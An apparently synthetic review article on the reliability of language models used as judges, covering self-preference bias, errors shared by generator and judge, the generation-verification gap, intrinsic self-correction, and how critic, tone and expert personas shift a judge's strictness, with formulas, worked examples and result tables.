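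The design would almost certainly have detected a bonus of five points, but it could easily have missed a bonus of two points. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result matters to its business, though the data are public. Recognition can have had only a small effect for these models and short descriptions.

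Żatuchin ran the same analysis on an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. This time there was an own-model bonus of about 0.15 on that study's scale, though text from the same model family gained nearly as much. The task may explain the difference. A passage written to answer a question contains the model's own answer, whereas a product description reveals little about what its writer believes. The model may later favour that passage because the content matches the answer it would give, rather than because of who wrote it or how it is worded.

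### Style and shared training

Chen and colleagues, the team behind *Beyond the Surface*, measure self-preference with the *DBG score*. It is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a reference panel of other models gives them. Write δ for the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, b for the judge's bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Then

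DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The same bias produces a larger DBG score when the two answers are close in quality. With b = 0.5, the score is 12.2 points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0) but only 1.8 points when the judge's answer is far better (δ = 3). A strong model that is compared with much weaker models can therefore have a low DBG score and still be quite biased.

To test the role of style, they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The scores fell but did not reach zero:

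| Judge | New style | DBG before, in points | DBG after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |

The large drops for the small judges are hard to interpret. In a separate check on 100 prompts, the panel preferred Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer to the 70B version's only 34% of the time. A judge choosing at random in the 8B model's place would pick the 8B answer 50% of the time, and so score 16 points. If rewriting by a strong third model brought the two answers closer in quality, that judge's score would fall even though it was still choosing at random. Chen and colleagues checked that the rewriting largely preserved the meaning of the answers, but that doesn't show whether it narrowed the gap in quality.

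They also trained two unrelated base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. (The paper labels the starting figures with the names of the Instruct versions, but they evidently belong to the base models.) The developers' own Instruct versions, which had different training, scored 6.1 and 7.6. The result fits the style explanation but does not rule out the others, because two models that learn to write alike also become harder to tell apart and more predictable to each other.

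Experiments in which judges never see their own text provide better evidence for shared training as a cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) used this design, and according to Żatuchin, its judges still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A judge might mistake a related model's text for its own, but a common style or common training data is a simpler explanation.

Another way to test the role of style is to have models select sentences instead of writing them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a pool of 200 ready-made sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Each model picked 20 of them as the basis for a story, and did this 30 times. The models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which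 model had made each one. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its selections 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

With all ten judges included, the models appeared to favour their own selections by 0.18 points, after correcting for selection quality and judge strictness. Two of the judges gave nearly everything the same one or two scores, and excluding them reduced the effect to 0.003 points. A second analysis kept all ten judges but let the effect vary between them, and again found no significant self-preference.

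Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. That argument is weaker than it looks, because perplexity depends on wording and word order, and here the same people wrote every sentence and the experimenters shuffled each list. The result may mean only that the judge has little to favour once the wording is no longer the model's own.

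A judge can favour text because of who the prompt says wrote it. When Chae and colleagues labelled a selection as the judge's own, its score rose regardless of who had made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models also tended to prefer the name of whichever model they currently identified as. It is less clear whether a judge works out the author of unlabelled text and favours the text for that reason.

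### Rewording the answers

If a judge recognises its own text by the wording, small edits should weaken both recognition and preference. Mahbub and Feng tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, where each model chose an option and gave a short reason. They looked at cases where the judge was wrong and its rival was right, and had another model replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms.

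Small edits to the judges' own answers made the judges more accurate. Kimi-K2 chose the correct rival answer 32.2% of the time instead of 28.8%, and Mistral-Small-24B 33.5% instead of 26.8%. The edits do not seem to have worked by making the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the same edits affected a judge less when another model had written the answer.

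Recognition also fell, but the two changes do not match well in size. Mistral-Small, which gained the most accuracy of the four additional judges listed, picked out its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edits and 7.1% after. A model that almost never identifies its own answers can hardly prefer them because it knows it wrote them. The synonyms may have helped by making the text slightly less predictable, which would fit the familiarity explanation.

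Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Both recognition and harmful self-preference increased, although the preference should have shrunk if wording were the only cue. They conclude that once the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. A judge might also weaken an argument it disagrees with while rewriting it, which would also increase the preference.

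Agreement would also explain why recognition and preference go together. In the unedited cases, the two correlated at 0.63. A judge that believes the answer is B may well choose B both when asked which answer is right and when asked which answer it wrote. Its belief would then cause both replies, and neither would cause the other. The swap control supports this reading. On these questions, it removes all of the self-preference of the two smallest judges and reduces Llama 4 Scout's from 35.3 points to 6.5.

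Mahbub and Feng also compared the influence of wording and belief by pairing the rival's correct option with reasoning in the judge's style, and the judge's wrong option with the rival's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the reasoning for it, while the two weaker judges became less accurate. So wording sometimes outweighed the stronger models' original answers, although a strong model may also write a better argument for the correct option than its rival did.

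### Changing the judge instead of the text

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) altered the judge's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it reads, rather than the text. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three unrelated models supplied the reference verdicts. One method takes the difference between the average activations for biased and unbiased verdicts. Adding this *steering vector* while the model judges pushes it towards unbiased verdicts.

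With authorship hidden, this vector reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself and 87% of its justified ones. A vector that simply made the judge choose the other summary would do almost the same, so the experiment is weak evidence that the model has a separate internal signal for favouring itself. A vector found by a different method reversed 97% of the unjustified votes and about half of the correct ones. Fine-tuning was more selective, correcting 49% of the unjustified votes and changing about a tenth of the correct ones.

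Barzdukas and colleagues also tried a prompt that reminded the judge of self-preference bias. It corrected none of the judge's unjustified votes for itself, so there is no sign here that a warning helps. The reported figures also show the judge reversing every justified vote for itself, which is so strange that the row of figures may contain an error.

A more structured prompt did better. Yang and colleagues had the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. In four models that favoured themselves, this lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5%, though LongCat-Flash-Chat's fell by 69.9% and the other three improved much less on average. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first did not reliably help. The idea behind the method is that a familiar style can improve a judge's impression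 of everything about an answer, and that separate choices limit this effect. The improvement is consistent with that idea, but Yang and colleagues did not distinguish a preference for the judge's own text from a preference for text by related models.

### What hiding the author leaves in place

Wataoka and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mahbub and Feng all measured self-preference in prompts that did not say who wrote each answer. Developers often remove the author's name to make a judge impartial, but this only prevents the effect of a label. If the judge favours predictable wording or a style it learned in training, removing the name leaves that cue in the answer.

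A persona prompt does not remove that cue either. If "you are a highly critical reviewer" lowers every score by one point, a judge that overrated its own answer by half a point still overrates it by half a point. The persona could in principle change how predictable the answer is, because perplexity depends on all the preceding text. These studies did not measure whether it does, or whether any change would affect the judge's own text more than its rival's.

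To keep the wording from swaying the judge, a developer has to change it, for instance by having a third model rewrite both answers, or use a judge that does not share the generator's habits. Rewriting requires an extra call and may alter the content. It also does not help when the judge prefers a wrong answer because it rates it as correct.

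## Errors that generator and judge share

A judge with no self-preference can still approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer itself. Suppose a generator answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. One judge misses a quarter of the wrong answers at random, so it approves 5 of them. A second judge shares the generator's misconception in 12 of the 20 cases and approves all 12. If it also misses a quarter of the other 8, it approves 14 wrong answers in total. If both judges approve all 80 correct answers, about 6% of the answers the first judge approves are wrong, compared with about 15% for the second.

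Running each judge again widens the difference. The first judge's errors are random, so another run would leave about one of the 5 wrong answers it passed, but the second judge would still pass at least 12 however many times it runs.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Two calls to one model share all of its misconceptions. Using a different model as the judge helps only if its misconceptions are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. For each pair of models, it measured how often they chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong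 options, and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% at random.

The 60% leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it does not correspond to the 12 out of 20 in the example. It does mean that when a second model is also wrong, its answer often gives no sign of the error.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in the accuracy of either model added more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models that agree on the right answer would then be marked as sharing an error.

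Kim and colleagues also simulated judges by marking other models' answers against one model's answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. These simulated judges never read a response, so a real judge might do better if the response contained a convincing argument.

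Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that did read the responses. Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The same models also answered the questions as multiple choice, which gave their true accuracy and a measure of how similar each was to each judge. The measure, called CAPA, is

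CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right option, and every question has k options, then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

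Two models that each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.65. If both are right on 72 questions and choose the same wrong option on 9 more, their observed agreement is 0.81 and their CAPA is 0.45, compared with zero for independent models.

Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41%).

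The result is a correlation, and a shared style could contribute to it. But shared mistakes would directly produce this pattern, and the judges marked answers as right or wrong rather than choosing a preferred answer. In a separate analysis of 130 models, more capable models from different developers also made more similar mistakes.

Evidence on newer judges is mixed. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for past values of a stock index. Both were more than 90% accurate, but they failed on the same questions over twice as often as expected by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, a different kind of judge. In some of these cases, the human raters may have followed an unwritten convention.

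By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average only 16% of their errors on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. The models judged whether an agent's work met each item on a list of requirements, and they differed in how strictly they read the items. This low overlap does not show that the models err independently. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges that are each wrong 20% of the time would overlap by only 11%.

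### When checking is easier than producing

Shared knowledge would matter less if a model could check an answer more reliably than it could produce one. For example, it is hard to find the factors of a large number but easy to check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Researchers call the difference between these abilities the *generation-verification gap*. When this gap is large, a model can catch many of its own mistakes without knowing anything new.

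Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the idea a formal definition. Let f be the generator, g the judge, and J(f) the average quality of the generator's responses. Let f[w(û_g)] be the same responses after the judge's scores û_g have determined, through a weighting rule w, how much each one counts. Then

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In the simplest case, the rule keeps only the responses that the judge accepts. Suppose half the responses are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 responses, the rule keeps 45 correct and 20 wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% to 69% and the gap is 19 points. A judge that accepted half as many of each, 45% and 20%, would have the same gap. The gap therefore measures how well the judge distinguishes correct responses from wrong ones, regardless of how strict it is. If the judge accepts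 both equally often, the gap is zero.

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families filter their own responses. On school maths problems, filtering usually improved the accuracy of medium and large models, but not of the smallest. On trivia questions, the gain in accuracy stayed below one point for every Qwen2 model, including the 72B version, which answered 41% correctly. They argue that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking adds little.

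On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking should be easy, filtering substantially helped only the largest models. Qwen2-72B solved 9% of the puzzles, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular judge. When Song and colleagues kept the judge fixed and used a better generator, filtering helped less because the remaining errors were harder to detect.

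Davidson and colleagues found a larger gap for facts. GPT-5.4 recalled the final scores of basketball games from around 2013 half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. The gap between recalling and checking was widest for facts that the training data covered moderately well. For facts with little coverage, such as old lottery numbers, the models could often neither recall nor check the answer.

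The two findings on facts are compatible. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge answers it had generated, which is the relevant test when a model reviews its own work. A model gave high probability to its own wrong answer, so that answer is probably harder for it to reject than a false answer from someone else.

Training can also leave a model unable to reject an outdated answer. When Davidson and colleagues taught small open models a fact and then a changed version of it, the models gave the new version when asked for the fact but judged both versions correct. More reasoning did not make GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 noticeably better at checking facts overall.

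Images pose a different problem, because checking an answer about an image may require reading the image again. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a new session. The models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Although the prompt did not say who had written each answer, all six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', with odds of acceptance 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

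Shared errors explain much of this, though it could look like self-preference. When the same models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, they made the same error, or a compatible one, 79% of the time.

Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower check. The model compared its first answer with a fresh attempt, turned the disagreement into one question about the image, and answered that question without seeing either earlier answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers it had accepted and overturned 12% of the correct ones. The model's weights did not change, so part of the original failure came from how the experimenters had posed the check.

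### Correcting an answer without help

If a model can recognise mistakes it could not avoid, asking it to review and revise its answer should raise its accuracy. Researchers call this revision *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside feedback, such as an answer key or test results.

In early tests, models became less accurate after reviewing their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer, review and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, because the review often led it to switch to another plausible option.

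Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some of them used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right. This raised GPT-4's maths score to 97.5%, since the model could no longer change a correct answer to a wrong one. In Self-Refine's writing task, where a text must include a given set of concepts, the first prompt described the task less fully than the feedback prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

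Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake in each. GPT-4, the best of five models at locating that mistake, was right only 53% of the time. When they told PaLM 2 where the mistake was and had it continue from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%.

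GPT-4 overlooked mistakes in alphabetical ordering in solutions written by PaLM 2. Missing knowledge can hardly explain this, and self-preference cannot, because GPT-4 was judging another model's work. Checking long reasoning was evidently a separate weakness. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a maths solution even when they had a correct solution to compare it with.

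### What has changed since 2023

Whether a second pass helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

change = (1 − accuracy) × recovery rate − accuracy × harm rate

The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the *harm rate* is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Suppose these are 40% and 4%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 18 points. A model that starts at 95% loses 1.8 points, even though its recovery rate is ten times its harm rate.

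Zhang tested 29 open models, including some trained for reasoning. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes/no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on maths, going from 17% to 43%, though it changed 19% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The 17% is so low for this model that the first prompt may have been at fault, as in Huang and colleagues' writing example. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model that started at 92%, corrected 27 wrong answers but made 31 correct ones wrong.

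Results are better where an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five model families on several tasks. One was SAT, where the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. The table compares SAT with the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles, and with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. Figures are percentages of all questions.

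| Model | Task | Right before | Right after | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH | 35.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | BBEH | 84.0 | 85.1 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | HLE | 13.5 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | HLE | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

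On SAT, the models changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 gained 6.5 points but changed well over half of its correct answers to wrong ones, which looks more like guessing again than checking. Across BBEH puzzle types, gains were larger where answers were easier to verify (a correlation of 0.65), though other language models rated how easy they were to verify. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same computation to generate several new answers and take the most common one. Huang and colleagues had found that such voting beat debate between copies of a model.

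The bigger change is that models now correct themselves while they work. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before answering. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 such chains and shorter ones from ordinary models. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per chain and the whole answer about 6 times. When they corrected a recent step, the new version was more likely to be right and to lead to the correct final answer. Checks of the whole answer were less useful, since earlier work cited in the paper found that most such checks only restate the answer.

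*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning to test whether the models would correct them. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, recovered so well that its results hardly changed. This is good evidence that reasoning models catch slips, but only weak evidence that they catch their own misconceptions. An inserted error is easier to notice than a misconception because it conflicts with what the model would otherwise have written.

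A separate review after the answer then has fewer errors to find. According to *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), reasoning models gained only marginally from added correction steps, probably because they had already made the easy corrections. The remaining errors may be the ones the model is least able to recognise. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 made 168 errors on 500 maths problems and recognised 82% of them when asked to check its solutions, while a DeepSeek model made 30 and recognised 57%. Thirty errors are too few for a precise figure, and the comparison counts only wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 may simply have been quicker to call any solution wrong.

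Outside feedback can help a model correct its errors. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares unaided self-correction with correction that uses a reliable checker, an answer key or a stronger source of feedback. Outside help improved on the baseline in every case the survey lists, while unaided correction often made results worse. In one of those cases, GPT-4 succeeded on 33.3% of code-repair tasks with its own feedback and on 52.6% with feedback from people.

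## What a critic persona changes in a judge

A developer who has no answer key or tests can still change the judge's instructions, often by adding a critic persona such as "you are a harsh reviewer". The judge will then probably reject more answers, but it may be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring strictness and discrimination separately

*Signal detection theory*, a method for analysing yes/no decisions, separates the two changes. It assumes that the judge has some level of suspicion about each answer and rejects every answer above a threshold. Wrong answers raise more suspicion on average, but some right answers look suspicious and some wrong ones look fine. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

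d-prime = z(recall) − z(false-rejection rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formula follows from placing the average right answer at 0, the average wrong answer at d-prime, and the threshold at c. The judge rejects right answers above c, so z(false-rejection rate) = −c. It also rejects wrong answers above c, so z(recall) = d-prime − c. Subtracting the first from the second removes c and leaves d-prime, which measures discrimination. The threshold c measures strictness, and a lower c means a stricter judge.

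Take a judge with a recall of 0.60 and a false-rejection rate of 0.10. Its d-prime is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. Suppose a harsh persona lowers the threshold from 1.28 to 0.67 and leaves d-prime unchanged. The false-rejection rate rises to 0.25 and recall to about 0.81. For 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, this gives:

| | Plain prompt | Harsh persona |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
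| Right answers rejected | 8 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Verdicts that are right | 84 | 76 |
| d-prime | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the critic persona, the judge catches four more wrong answers and rejects twelve more right ones. That is worthwhile if missing a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one, which may be true of a safety check. It is less worthwhile in a drafting loop, where each rejection leads to a revision that could spoil a right answer.

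Recall minus the false-rejection rate, a cruder measure, rises from 50 to 56 points in this example, although the judge is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. D-prime also has a weakness, because it relies on the assumed bell curves. If suspicion varies more among wrong answers than among right ones, moving the threshold alone can change d-prime.

In the same model, harshness does little about shared errors. If the generator gets 12 answers wrong because of a misconception the judge shares, those answers look right to the judge, so it rejects them about as often as right answers. At the false-rejection rates in the table, it would catch about one of the 12 with the plain prompt and three with the harsh persona. With the harsh persona, it would also reject 12 more right answers.

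### Tone and wording move the threshold

Even small changes in a prompt can change a judge's strictness. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, varied tone rather than persona. They had eight models rate how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the ratings with those of human assessors. The models rated 3,498 query-passage pairs, except for the three largest, which rated only 40% of them. The scoring rules stayed the same, while the text around them ranged over five levels from rude to highly deferential, with three wordings at each level.

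Zhang and Li predicted that a change of tone would improve agreement with people only when it brought the judge's average score closer to theirs. Let Δ be the judge's average score under a neutral prompt minus the human average, and let D be the change in the judge's average that a new tone causes. Then

alignment change = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

If a judge scores 0.5 points too high and a rude prompt lowers its scores by 0.2, its error shrinks to 0.3 points. The alignment change is −0.2, and agreement should rise. If another judge already scores 0.1 points too low, the same reduction increases its error to 0.3 points, so the alignment change is +0.2 and agreement should fall.

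The results fitted this prediction. Across seven judges, the correlation between alignment change and the change in agreement was −0.683 (p = 0.019). Zhang and Li measured the two quantities on different halves of the queries, so that chance errors in the same scores could not produce the correlation. They analysed the eighth judge, a reasoning model, separately.

Tone barely affected most judges. The exception was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 0.54 points too high under the neutral prompt. Both the rudest and the most deferential prompts made it stricter, and its agreement with people, corrected for chance, rose from 0.43 to about 0.48. The same shift could have lowered its agreement with more lenient human assessors, so the gain does not mean that it had become better at recognising relevant passages.

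Lowering every score by the same amount would not change the order of the passages, so their order is a further check on whether the shift was uniform. Across all the changes of tone, average ranking quality moved by at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some passages did change places, so the shift was not perfectly uniform.

The study's correlation does not prove that strictness caused the changes in agreement, and the study used only three wordings per level. One wording lowered a Gemini model's agreement from 0.45 to 0.27, while two equally polite wordings had no such effect. Some rude prompts also told the judge not to explain itself, so they changed more than tone.

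An explicit instruction about the threshold has a much larger effect. In Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, five models judged whether an AI agent had acted safely from records of its actions. Each model judged the same 200 cases under both a strict and a lenient policy. The policies covered the same risks but set different thresholds, such as "any violation" against "clear and significant violations".

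Switching from the strict policy to the lenient one changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest of the five judges, changed 59%. Of the 516 changes across all the judges, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe". The judges followed the instruction, but these changes don't measure how well they tell safe cases from unsafe ones, because the policy also defines which verdict is correct. The rates may also be higher than in ordinary use, because half the cases in the sample were ambiguous, compared with about 10% in the full collection.

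Wording that should not matter also changed some verdicts. Weng and colleagues moved the exceptions in a policy to the front without changing its meaning, and up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the normal variation between runs. Adding irrelevant details, such as a version number, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". A developer who adds a critic persona should therefore compare it with a neutral addition to the prompt, since other extra text may have the same effect.

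### Personas given to judges

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, on five small open models. The judges marked answers to maths, science and general questions as correct or incorrect, either in a few words or after reasoning at length. Each accuracy figure comes from 64,824 verdicts. These are some of the results, in percent:

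| Judge | Verdict | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | quick | 89.5 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Phi-4 | quick | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | quick | 87.6 | 89.0 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | quick | 86.8 | 86.7 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | after reasoning | 83.7 | 78.3 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | after reasoning | 87.6 | 75.7 | 86.5 |

Laddha and colleagues emphasise that the top judges' accuracy varied by at most 0.55 points across the six personas. That figure describes the quick verdicts of Qwen3-14B and Phi-4. When Phi-4 reasoned first, its accuracy varied by 1.36 points, and the accuracy of weaker judges varied far more. The strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by almost 12 points, apparently because the model began to reject correct answers. The lenient persona told judges to forgive errors, and Llama-3.1-8B seems to have accepted wrong answers as a result.

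Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts improved under all six personas. The strict and lenient personas both helped, so a change in strictness probably didn't cause the improvement. Perhaps any additional instruction would have helped this model.

The strongest judges' stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt gave them the correct answer, which left little for a persona to influence. A persona could also have changed the mix of errors without changing the accuracy.

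Relevance judging has no answer key, so a persona can affect the ratings more. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, gave six models from 2024 a standard rating prompt, then added a line assigning a persona. The persona closest to a critic was an evidence checker, which was told to penalise speculative or unsupported claims.

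The evidence checker persona did not reliably improve agreement with human ratings. GPT-4o's agreement fell by 0.080 and 0.116 on the two sets of queries, more than under any of the other seven personas. Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 0.102 and 0.047. For the other four models, the changes ranged from −0.014 to +0.023. The judges saw summaries of about 80 tokens instead of full documents, so the evidence checker had little to check. It might do better with the full text.

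Mohtadi and colleagues also tried personas unrelated to the query, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a question about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing. On the older set of queries, irrelevant personas raised Qwen2.5-72B's agreement with people by 0.021 and 0.039, depending on the source of the persona descriptions. Experts in the subject raised it by 0.018 and 0.010. These differences are small and come from 54 queries, but they don't suggest that the model used the persona's expertise. For the stronger models, personas mostly made the scores stricter or more lenient and changed the ranking of search systems little.

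Demographic personas seem to work in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) had 23 open models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, with and without a profile such as "woman", and compared the ratings with those of real annotators from the same group. Women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the "woman" profile raised the offensiveness ratings of instruction-tuned models, the kind normally used as judges, by 0.039.

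Whether a profile helped depended on the model's original error. The judges rated politeness too low, averaging 0.38 against 0.58 for people, so profiles that raised the ratings generally brought them closer to the human ones. On offensiveness, profiles that raised the ratings worsened the match with people, with a correlation of −0.93 between the change in ratings and the change in match. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that a profile pushes all ratings in a direction that has no reliable connection to the group it names. Zhang and Li found something similar with tone, where a shift in scores helped only if it happened to be towards the human scores.

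### Expert personas and knowledge

A judge without an answer key often has to solve the problem itself, so an expert persona would help if it made the model more accurate. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether expert personas do this, using six models on 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry. It used personas such as "a world-class expert in physics" and ran every question 25 times under each prompt.

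On the science questions, no expert persona reliably improved any model. The only significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which raised its accuracy by 9.8 points. On the other set, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained significantly from five expert personas, including 8.9 points from the engineer. The other five models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses on that set. Basil and colleagues treat the gains in both Gemini models as quirks of those models.

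Some personas made models worse. On the science questions, o4-mini was less accurate with the persona of a layperson, a young child or a toddler. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a persona from the wrong field, it declined to answer in about 10.6 of 25 attempts, usually giving lack of expertise as the reason. So a persona can keep a model from using knowledge it has, but there is little sign that it adds knowledge the model lacks. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they were answering questions rather than judging answers.

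*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that expert personas help on tasks that depend on alignment, such as behaving as people prefer, and hurt on tasks that require retrieving knowledge, as described by Ji, Lee and colleagues in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026).

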